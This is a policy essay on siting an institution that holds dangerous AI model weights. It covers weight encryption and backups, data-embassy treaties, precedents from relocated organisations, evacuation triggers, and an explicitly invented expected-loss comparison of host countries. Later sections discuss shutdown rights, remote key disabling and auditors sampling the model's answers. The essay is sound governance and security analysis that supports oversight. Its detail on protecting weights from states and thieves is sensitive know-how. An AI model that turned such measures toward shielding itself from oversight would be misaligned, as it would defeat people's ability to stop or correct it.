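The custodian can make copying harder by requiring three key-holders for every restart. If officials unplugged the servers and carried them off, the decrypted weights would disappear from memory, leaving only encrypted disks. Officials who brought a competent engineer and left the power on might be able to copy the decrypted weights. Some chips also encrypt their memory while the model runs, but researchers with physical access have broken several such protections.

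Engineers have run large models with different layers in different places, passing partial results over the internet. This is slow, but a custodian whose users can wait a day for an answer might tolerate it. If the layers were split between countries, each host could seize only part of the weights. But any one host could stop the whole system, and the custodian would have to secure several buildings against the best intelligence agencies.

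More sites also mean more places to steal from. The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) notes that spreading computing over several sites expands the attack surface, while concentrating it increases the damage from a single breach. If each site with a complete, running model had a 5% chance per year of losing its weights to spies, three such sites would have a 14% chance per year of at least one theft. This is a strong argument against running several copies, especially since nobody is known to have reached RAND's top security level at even one site.

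The argument is much weaker against encrypted backups. If a thief has a 5% chance of getting the encrypted file and an independent 5% chance of getting each share, the chance of getting the file and at least three shares is about 0.006%. The real figure would be higher, because a skilled agency that got one share would probably have a better than 5% chance of getting the next, but the running copy would still be the easier target.

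The custodian should therefore run one copy and store encrypted backups in other countries. It should also prepare a second site where it can start the model if it loses the first, but keep decrypted weights out of that site until then.

### Data embassies

The second site could be a data embassy, a facility abroad where a state keeps its servers and which the host treats as inviolable. Estonia, which runs many of its public services online and suffered large cyberattacks in 2007, signed the first data embassy agreement with Luxembourg in June 2017. It chose ten datasets to back up there, including its land, business and population registries, according to e-Estonia (2020).

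Luxembourg's parliament published the text in the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi* (2017). Several of its terms would suit a custodian:

- Luxembourg officials may not enter the room without Estonia's approval.
- All data and information systems in the room count as Estonian archives. This wording would remove much of the doubt about whether model weights are documents or equipment.
- The equipment and software licences are immune from every form of legal process.
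- Luxembourg must protect the room to the same level as its own facilities.
- Either side can end the agreement with 24 months' notice. Even then, Luxembourg may hand the archives only to Estonia's authorised representative.

If Luxembourg can't identify Estonia's legal representative, it must guard the archives as it would its own until one can receive them. This would help if an invader occupied Estonia and appointed a new government. A custodian needs a similar clause in case a hostile host replaces its board, and the clause should name the people abroad who could then give instructions.

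Estonia's data centre in Luxembourg is not legally an embassy, and nobody who works there gets immunity, according to the Luxembourg government's notes to parliament. Luxembourg law also applies where international and EU law leave gaps. Estonia's chief information officer therefore overstated the agreement in telling Euronews (2019) that the site was "our territory, our jurisdiction." According to Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data*, Estonia had wanted a separate agreement because it was unclear whether the ordinary treaty on embassies covered servers, and it did not want to leave the question to a court.

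Luxembourg may assume Estonia's consent to enter the premises in a fire or another emergency that needs immediate action and could endanger safety. This is harmless for land records, but a government could argue that a dangerous AI is always such an emergency. A custodian should therefore ask for a list of emergencies limited to fires, floods and similar accidents.

Only states can sign an agreement like Estonia's in its current form. However, Luxembourg's government noted that international organisations already had data centres in the country, so a treaty-based custodian could cite that as a precedent.

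The idea has since spread from storing backups to running AI. At Davos in January 2026, the Swiss diplomat Alexandre Fasel called for a "Vienna Convention for digital embassies", named after the treaty that protects ordinary embassies, and presented Switzerland as a good host, according to Digital Watch's *Digital Embassies for Sovereign AI* (2026). Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, said that many countries lacked the water and energy for their own data centres. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, launched a commercial version at Davos the same day, according to Gulf News' *G42 unveils Digital Embassies to let nations deploy AI with full control*.

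The World Economic Forum published a framework for these arrangements later in the year that allows organisations as well as countries to be guests. It describes two legal routes, a treaty like Estonia's or a host-country law that lets foreign data stay under foreign law, of the kind Bahrain has passed and Saudi Arabia has drafted. A host law is quicker to use, but the host can repeal it on its own, so a treaty suits a custodian better even if the negotiations take years. Neither route would remove American control over the chips.

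### The International Labour Organization leaves Geneva

Moving an institution is much harder than storing a file abroad. The International Labour Organization, which sets standards for working conditions, fled Geneva in 1940 for fear that Germany would invade or surround Switzerland.

According to Mayer's *The ILO during World War II*, the ILO had started planning by February 1939, when its governing body set up a committee on emergency measures, and it cut its staff from 498 to 316, partly to save money. It also leased a hotel in the French town of Vichy as a refuge for 50 officials. In the summer of 1940 the French government that had made peace with Germany moved to Vichy, and the ILO's director, John Winant, cancelled the plan.

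Winant then had to find another place during a war. London was under threat, the Azores were too remote, and the US Senate would probably have refused immunity to staff from countries at war. Canada agreed to take the ILO. In August Winant told the members that it was moving to Montreal, although he couldn't get the agreement of the workers' representative who chaired one of the ILO's main groups.

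Only 40 officials made the move, about 8% of the pre-war staff. Others stayed in Geneva, went home as national correspondents or joined branch offices, according to ICAO. Those who moved waited a month in Lisbon, partly because the Vichy government refused to let French officials go to Canada. The French staff had to stay in the United States, at least temporarily. Canada did not settle the organisation's immunities until August 1941, a year after the decision to move.

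The ILO survived and returned to Geneva in 1948. Mayer contrasts it with the League of Nations, whose secretary-general, Joseph Avenol, sympathised with Germany and its allies. Princeton offered the League refuge in June 1940, but Avenol refused. The League lost 85% of its officials. Some of its economists still reached Princeton that year, where the group grew from 11 to 35, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *The League of Nations at IAS*. An institution can lose its chance to escape because one person refuses to leave, so a custodian shouldn't give its director sole power to block a move.

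### The European Medicines Agency leaves London

The European Medicines Agency, which evaluates medicines for the EU, had about 900 staff in London when Britain voted to leave the EU in June 2016. EU governments took until November 2017 to choose a new city. Amsterdam and Milan tied, and Amsterdam won when the governments drew lots. The agency moved into temporary offices in March 2019 and its permanent building in January 2020.

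The European Medicines Agency moved from London to Amsterdam peacefully, between two friendly countries, and arrived 33 months after the Brexit referendum. Even so, in August 2018 the agency expected to lose about 30% of its staff. It postponed some work, including the publication of clinical trial data, to keep evaluating medicines. It might have lost many more staff by moving to another city. In a 2017 survey, about 80% of staff said they would probably go to Amsterdam, but fewer than 30% said so for several other candidate cities.

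The European Medicines Agency's London lease ran until 2039, with no right to leave early, and the remaining rent and charges came to roughly £500 million. The agency argued in court that Brexit would end the lease, but lost in February 2019. It later sublet the building to a company but remained responsible for the lease.

A custodian with 60 staff would lose 18 people if 30% left. If only 8% moved, as at the ILO, five would remain to run the AI, vet users and guard the building. The custodian would also have to move a machine that a hostile government wanted, which neither organisation had to do.

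### What to arrange before a crisis

The host agreement for the second site, like the one for the first, needs to be in force before the custodian decrypts the model there. The ILO could work for a year without settled immunities because its papers posed little danger.

An encrypted copy of the weights should be at the second site before a crisis. The limit on outgoing data that slows thieves would also slow the owners, so staff would have to carry the encrypted file out on a disk, and do the same for each new version. Since 2016, US export rules have generally not treated the transfer of properly encrypted technology as an export, as long as nobody stores it in Russia or an arms-embargoed country. Giving someone the key can still be an export, and other countries have their own rules, so the custodian should get its permits in advance.

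The spare chips bought as a precaution against sanctions would be more useful at the second site than in a local warehouse. Suppose the main site uses 800 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A 2-terabyte model needs at least 25 such chips to hold its weights. A second site with 160 spares could therefore run the model, at perhaps a fifth of the usual speed, which might be enough for epidemics and other urgent work. The custodian should have the supplier deliver these chips directly to the second site, since moving them between countries later could require an American licence.

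Moving the people takes the most preparation. About ten employees should know how to run the whole system, and a few of them should already live near the second site. The others and their families need residence permits they can use at once. The custodian should choose people of several nationalities for this group, so that one government can't stop the move by holding back its citizens, as Vichy France did. Before choosing the site, the custodian can easily ask staff which cities they would accept.

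The custodian should also keep some of its reserve at a bank in the second country, register a legal entity there, and insist on a right to leave its leases early. If the board can't communicate freely, members outside the host country should be able to order the move themselves.

The model left behind may be the hardest problem. A host left with the running servers would have the weights, even if all the staff got out safely. Staff must be able to shut down the model and wipe the disks before they leave, and the host agreement should recognise their right to do so. A hostile government might still call this destruction of evidence and arrest them. It would be safer if the key-holders abroad could disable the stored key remotely, so that nobody in the building could restart the model.

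The World Economic Forum recommends regularly practising moving work between sites. Once a year, a custodian could assemble three shares of a practice key, start a harmless model at the second site and answer test questions. Using the real weights would make the exercise more realistic but expose them to a second host.

### When to leave

Moving even a well-prepared custodian would probably take weeks, much longer than copying the weights. A custodian that waited until officials demanded the weights would usually be too late. The rules should therefore require it to act on warning signs, starting with steps that do little harm if the alarm is false.

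| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| A government bill would give officials new powers over AI systems or weaken immunity | Ask the host for a written exemption and check that the second site is ready |
| The host refuses visas to key-holders, or gives notice to end the agreement | Send essential staff to the second site and replace the affected key-holders |
| The host enters a war, or its courts refuse to apply the agreement | Vote within days on moving the running model |
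| Officials demand the weights or control of the guardrail, or enter without consent | Shut down the running model at once and restart it only in another country |

The custodian should set deadlines for deciding whether to move, because people tend to hope a dispute will pass. It should also require a vote to stay, not just to leave. For example, if the host gave two years' notice, the move would begin after 60 days unless two-thirds of the board voted to wait.

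If the host's ministers saw staff leaving and disks being wiped, they might seize the system before it could be moved. The custodian can reduce this danger by telling the host about the plan from the start and holding exercises every year, so that a few engineers travelling abroad would not be mistaken for a move. It could also give the host a reason to wait, for instance by promising that the country's hospitals would keep their access to the system after a peaceful move and lose it after a seizure.

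## Making the choice: a worked comparison and the terms to negotiate

A custodian has the most bargaining power before it chooses a seat. Canada lobbied hard to keep the UN aviation agency once Qatar had offered it a new home, but a host that already has the servers on its soil has little reason to make concessions. Founders should therefore do as much as possible before they commit themselves, in this order:

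1. Set a few conditions that exclude a seat outright.
2. Estimate the losses from seizure, shutdown and theft at each remaining seat.
3. Change the estimates and see whether the ranking changes.
4. Negotiate with the two best candidates at once, then repeat the comparison with the terms each one offers.

### Conditions that exclude a seat

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) faced a similar choice when it needed a host for its reserve of low-enriched uranium, which is now in Kazakhstan. The reserve is for countries that can't buy reactor fuel on the market, but the uranium could be used in a bomb if enriched further. According to World Nuclear News' *Kazakhstan signs IAEA 'fuel bank' agreement*, the host had to be a country without nuclear weapons and fully open to the agency's inspectors. The first condition ruled out the United States, Russia and China without anyone having to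 estimate how far to trust them.

A custodian might set four conditions:

- It can buy and replace advanced chips there. China fails for now, because organisations with headquarters there need an American licence.
- The host's law allows immunity for a body of the custodian's kind from the day the weights arrive. Canada passes only if at least two governments set up the organisation.
- The host accepts in writing that staff may switch off the system, wipe the disks and leave.
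- The host has no nuclear weapons. This is a crude test, but a state with weapons laboratories could put the AI's answers to immediate military use.

The list of conditions should stay short, because a condition such as "no American control over the chips" would rule out every country. The last of the four conditions excludes both great powers, but the comparison below includes one to show what founders would give up by excluding it.

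### A comparison with invented numbers

Seizure here means that the host takes the weights or forces the custodian to work for it. Shutdown means that a state stops the system for good, and theft means that someone other than the host copies the weights. For each seat, founders multiply the chance $p$ of each event over ten years by the harm $H$ it would do, and add the results to get the expected loss:

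$$L = p_{\text{seizure}}H_{\text{seizure}} + p_{\text{shutdown}}H_{\text{shutdown}} + p_{\text{theft}}H_{\text{theft}}$$

All the numbers in this comparison are invented, because nobody has good data on how often states seize AI systems. The example only shows how the method works. It sets the harm of seizure at 10, shutdown at 3 and theft at 8.

| Seat | Chance of seizure | Chance of shutdown | Chance of theft | Expected loss |
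|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great power | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 4.0 |
| Canada | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 2.95 |
| Switzerland | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 2.95 |
| Treaty organisation | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 2.9 |

The great power's loss, for example, is 0.30 × 10 + 0.20 × 3 + 0.05 × 8 = 4.0. The great power guards the system best but is the most likely to seize it. The treaty organisation has the strongest protection against seizure, but it also has the highest chance of a shutdown because its members may quarrel or stop paying. In this example, its servers are in a small country, so spies can reach them as easily as they can reach a Swiss custodian's.

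### How the ranking changes

The harm of theft is one of the hardest numbers to agree on. If we leave it open and call it $H$, the expected losses are:

- Great power: $3.6 + 0.05H$
- Canada: $1.75 + 0.15H$
- Switzerland: $1.35 + 0.20H$
- Treaty organisation: $1.3 + 0.20H$

The treaty organisation and Canada tie when $1.3 + 0.20H = 1.75 + 0.15H$, which gives $H = 9$. Canada and the great power tie at $H = 18.5$. The treaty organisation is therefore best below 9, Canada from 9 to 18.5, and the great power above 18.5. Switzerland is never best because it is always 0.05 behind the treaty organisation.

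Theft could well be worse than seizure, because a host that seizes the weights will probably guard its copy, while a thief may sell copies to several buyers, who can each resell them. Founders who agree would rate theft above 10, and Canada would lead. They would prefer the great power only if they thought theft was nearly twice as bad as seizure.

The other two harms matter as well. Each row below changes one number and leaves the rest as they were.

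| Change | Great power | Canada | Switzerland | Treaty organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm of shutdown rises from 3 to 5 | 4.4 | 3.45 | 3.45 | 3.5 |
| Harm of seizure falls from 10 to 4 | 2.2 | 2.35 | 2.59 | 2.66 |
| Harm of seizure falls to 0 | 1.0 | 1.95 | 2.35 | 2.5 |

If hospitals came to depend on the AI, a shutdown would do more harm, and the treaty organisation would drop to third. Switzerland can also come first on its own, for instance if shutdown counts as 5 and theft as 7.

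The original gap between the treaty organisation and its two closest rivals is 0.05, which equals half a percentage point in the chance of seizure. Nobody can estimate that chance so precisely, so the founders should treat the three smaller seats as tied. The great power's last place is more robust. With the original harms, its chance of seizure would have to fall from 30% to below 19% before it came first.

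### What the comparison hides

The probabilities are guesses, and giving them to two decimal places makes them look more precise than they are. Founders can ask several people, including at least one supporter of each seat, to estimate them separately, and then run the comparison with the highest and lowest answers. If a seat wins only with its own supporters' estimates, those estimates may be biased.

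Simple addition also ignores links between the losses. Once a host has seized the weights, a later theft may do little extra harm. If we count theft only when no seizure has happened, and assume the two are independent, Canada's loss falls to 2.83 and the treaty organisation's to 2.84, which puts Canada narrowly first.

One American decision about chips could stop a custodian in Canada, in Switzerland or under a treaty, so a Swiss backup might fail on the same day as the Canadian original. The table doesn't show this shared risk because it lists each seat separately.

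The deepest disagreement is about whether seizure by a democratic state is a loss. Some people would rather see an elected government hold a dangerous AI than a board that nobody voted for. If they count such a seizure as no harm, the United States comes out far ahead, as the last row of the table shows. But foreigners can't vote in the host's elections, and the next government may be worse than the one that took the weights. The founders should settle this disagreement among themselves before they argue about probabilities, because better data won't resolve it.

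### Clauses to seek in a host agreement

Good terms can matter more than the choice between the three smaller seats. On the invented scale, a clause that cut the chance of seizure by three percentage points would be worth 0.3, six times the gap between those seats. The same cut in the chance of a shutdown would be worth only 0.09, so if founders have to trade one protection for the other, they should give up protection against shutdown first.

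They should write down their minimum terms before talks begin. Members of the International Criminal Court did this in September 2002, when they adopted basic principles for the court's agreement with the Netherlands. Six clauses are especially important for a custodian.

The first term should make the servers and weights inviolable. The International Criminal Court's agreement protects the court's documents as broadly as CERN's treaty protects CERN's, and it also covers materials sent to or from the court. A custodian's agreement should also name weights, query logs and keys. A host might refuse because it doesn't want a dangerous machine in a building that its safety inspectors can't enter. Kazakhstan had the same worry about uranium. *On the ratification of the Agreement* (Republic of Kazakhstan, 2016) lets the country's nuclear regulators enter the uranium store without the IAEA's consent,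 but the operator must record and report each visit. A custodian could offer similar access to fire and electrical inspectors if they left their phones and storage devices outside, since a disk holding the weights, unlike a steel cylinder of uranium, would fit in a pocket.

A ban on requisition would stop the host from taking the system for its own use. The Bank for International Settlements in Basel, which serves central banks, has strong wording to copy. Its *Basic Texts* (2019) record that its property is immune from requisition and seizure "in time of peace and in time of war". Switzerland also promised six other governments in 1930 not to change the bank's charter without their agreement, so a breach would wrong those governments as well as the bank. A host might refuse such a ban because its ministers wouldn't want to tell voters that the army can't use the most capable machine in the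 country. The custodian shouldn't offer wartime access in return, because the host's rivals would stop trusting the custodian. It could instead offer every country emergency help with epidemics and failing power grids on the same terms.

The host should also have to give notice and go to arbitration before it issues any order to the custodian. Existing agreements contain parts of such a clause. Kazakhstan must consult the IAEA, and go to arbitration if they disagree, before it withdraws a privilege for abuse. If Dutch law conflicts with the International Criminal Court's internal rules, the court's rules apply on its premises until the dispute is settled. The usual procedure for appointing arbitrators is slow, so a custodian should name its arbitrators in advance. Estonia and Luxembourg have three months to agree on arbitrators for their data centre before either can ask the International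 Court of Justice's president to appoint them, according to the text published by the Chambre des Députés. Under Kazakhstan's agreement, appointing arbitrators could take about a year.

A host will object that it can't wait for arbitrators while somebody is using the AI to design a virus. The custodian could let the host order an immediate 72-hour pause while the arbitrators decide whether to extend it. The weights would stay encrypted and in place. The custodian would be accepting easier temporary shutdowns in return for protection against seizure, which is a good trade if seizure is the greater harm.

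Visas are easier to agree on. Officials of the International Criminal Court have a right to enter and leave the Netherlands, and their visas are free and issued as promptly as possible. Kazakhstan's agreement with the IAEA adds that official work for the agency can never be a reason to keep someone out or expel them. A host might fear that a spy will enter posing as an engineer. The custodian could submit names early, give the host two weeks to object with reasons, and let the arbitrators decide disputed cases. The host could still exclude a known spy, but it couldn't lock the system by leaving applications unanswered.

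Both agreements give the institution the same priority for electricity as essential government bodies if the supply fails. A custodian with 800 chips would need about a megawatt, which is little for a national grid. Even so, a minister may not want to explain why it had power when homes did not. The custodian could promise to run only a fifth of its chips during a shortage and to pay for its own generators.

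The right to leave with the hardware will probably be the hardest to obtain. The Dutch agreement exempts articles for the court's official use from all export restrictions. Kazakhstan grants the IAEA a similar exemption but requires a list of the goods 90 days before they move and the route 30 days before. Giving a hostile host 90 days' warning would be dangerous for a custodian trying to leave. The custodian could instead file an updated list every year and keep the right to move anything on it at a day's notice.

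The institution also needs a way through neighbouring countries. Kazakhstan is landlocked, so the IAEA's board approved a transit agreement with Russia together with the host agreement. Switzerland is landlocked too, and trucks carrying servers out of Geneva would have to cross France or another neighbour. Any Swiss plan should therefore include a transit agreement with an EU country. American re-export rules would still apply to the chips.

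A host that has paid for a building won't want the custodian to leave, possibly for a rival. The custodian could agree to repay part of the subsidy if it left early without a breach by the host, for example 70% after three years of a ten-year agreement. It could also agree on a list of acceptable destinations. Kazakhstan's agreement with the IAEA sensibly divides the cost of moving the uranium abroad. Kazakhstan pays if its own breach causes the move, and the IAEA pays if the agreement expires. The agreement runs for ten years at a time, and one side can end it early only after a serious breach by the other. That is safer than Switzerland's agreements with CERN and the International Committee of the Red Cross, which Switzerland can end at any time with two years' notice.

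A host may want more than money. Estonia pays Luxembourg €200,000 to €300,000 a year for its data centre, Euronews reported, but the IAEA pays Kazakhstan only one euro a year to store its uranium reserve, and Kazakhstan covers the electricity and local staff. Kazakhstan gave up the nuclear weapons it inherited from the Soviet Union, and hosting the reserve added to its reputation as a responsible nuclear country. A custodian could offer a similar boost in reputation to a government that wants to be known for AI safety.

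### From nonprofit to treaty

Founders can register a nonprofit within weeks, but a treaty takes longer. It makes sense to start with the nonprofit, use it to hire staff and draft rules, then seek a host agreement and finally a treaty. The uranium reserve roughly followed this path. Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Vol. 19 No. 32* reported that a White House spokesman credited the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, with conceiving and first funding it. The nonprofit pledged $50 million on condition that governments added $100 million. NS Energy reported that the resulting $150 million, from donors including the United States, the EU, Kuwait and Norway, would cover the reserve's first ten years.

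| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| The nonprofit makes its pledge | September 2006 |
| The IAEA's board approves the reserve | December 2010 |
| Kazakhstan offers to host it | July 2011 |
| The IAEA and Kazakhstan sign the host agreement | August 2015 |
| The agreement takes effect | January 2017 |
| The first uranium arrives | October 2019 |

Thirteen years is far too long for a custodian to wait, given how fast AI is improving. Copying an existing agreement is quicker, but Monaco, which followed Estonia's model, still needed about two and a half years to arrange a data centre in Luxembourg, according to the Luxembourg government's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*.

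The years without immunity can be the most dangerous. Suppose, again using invented numbers, that a custodian has a 4% chance each year of losing its weights to the host without immunity, and a 0.5% chance with it. The risk over three years without immunity is 11.5%, more than twice the 4.9% risk over ten years with it.

The institution is safest during those years if it holds nothing worth seizing. Kazakhstan and the IAEA agreed that no uranium would enter the storage facility until the agency was satisfied that the reserve could be established. A nonprofit could likewise build its data centre and test it with a harmless model, and receive the dangerous one only after the host agreement takes effect.

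If the AI already exists, the custodian can use the terms of another institution's host agreement until it has its own. The International Criminal Court did this after it came into existence in July 2002. The Dutch treaty series Tractatenblad records that the court and the Netherlands exchanged notes that November, based on the host agreement for the UN's Yugoslavia tribunal, which was also in The Hague. This arrangement covered the court until its own agreement took effect in March 2008. A custodian in Geneva could likewise ask for the terms given to the International Committee of the Red Cross. Swiss law, as reprinted by the United Nations (2008), also lets the foreign ministry grant immunity for a limited time to bodies that qualify.

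Until some protection is in force, the custodian should keep the weights encrypted, split the key between countries, and decrypt the model only for work that can't wait. It should delete query logs as early as safety allows. The governments that fund the custodian could also promise in their grant contracts not to demand the weights. This wouldn't bind a court or another country, but it would make a demand more embarrassing.

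The final treaty need not turn the nonprofit into an intergovernmental organisation. The Bank for International Settlements is a company with shares, and some of its first shareholders were private investors. A 1930 treaty required Switzerland to give the bank a charter that overrides any conflicting Swiss law. States could protect an existing custodian in the same way and leave its own board in charge. They would have less control over the AI than they would as members of an organisation like CERN, so they might want stronger safeguards in return.

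### The objection that it would answer to no one

Critics can object that a custodian beyond any state's reach is accountable to nobody, whereas a government can at least lose an election. A board with legal immunity could favour its friends, cause a disaster through carelessness or sell dangerous answers from the AI, and no judge could order it to open its files.

Institutions with legal immunity have done great harm. In 2010, UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti, and the epidemic killed about 10,000 people. The UN rejected the victims' claims for compensation in 2013, and American courts upheld its immunity. In March 1939, after Germany had occupied Prague, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) carried out an order to transfer about 23 tonnes of Czechoslovak gold to the German central bank. The Czechoslovak central bank had signed the order under duress, and immunity did not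 lead the BIS to question it.

Abecassis and colleagues recommend combining oversight by member states with freedom for the managers, to get "accountability without paralysis", but leave the details to the members. A custodian could start by accepting a duty to waive its staff's immunity, like the one that applies to delegates to the International Criminal Court. Governments must waive their delegates' immunity if it would obstruct justice and waiving it wouldn't harm the court's work. Under the same duty, the authorities could prosecute an engineer who sold answers, while the weights stayed inviolable. The duty is weak if the institution decides for itself whether to waive immunity, as institutions usually do, so an outside panel of judges should decide for the custodian.

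Founders can also exclude some activities from immunity from the start. Customers of the Bank for International Settlements can sue it over banking transactions unless they have agreed to arbitration. A custodian could allow claims for injury, carry insurance to pay them, and have them decided by arbitrators who could read secret records.

Outside auditors could check whether the custodian follows its own rules. Suppose they read a random sample of 300 answers a year inside the secure building. If 1% of all answers broke the rules, the chance of finding at least one would be

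$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$$

If only one answer in 10,000 broke them, the chance would be about 3%. Random checks can therefore expose habitual favouritism but will usually miss a single corrupt answer. The auditors should also read every answer the guardrail rated nearly too dangerous to give. They should come from rival countries and serve fixed terms, and the custodian should have no say in their reappointment.

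Auditors can only complain, so someone outside the custodian needs the power to stop it, though nobody needs the power to copy the weights. For example, two-thirds of the states that protect the custodian could order a shutdown or replace the board. This would make a politically motivated shutdown more likely. If the chance rose from 0.30 to 0.40, the expected loss in the invented comparison would rise by 0.3. But that comparison leaves out misuse by the custodian itself. If such misuse would be as harmful as seizure, and outside control cut its chance from 0.10 to 0.05, the expected loss would fall by 0.5, which is more than the increase from extra shutdowns.
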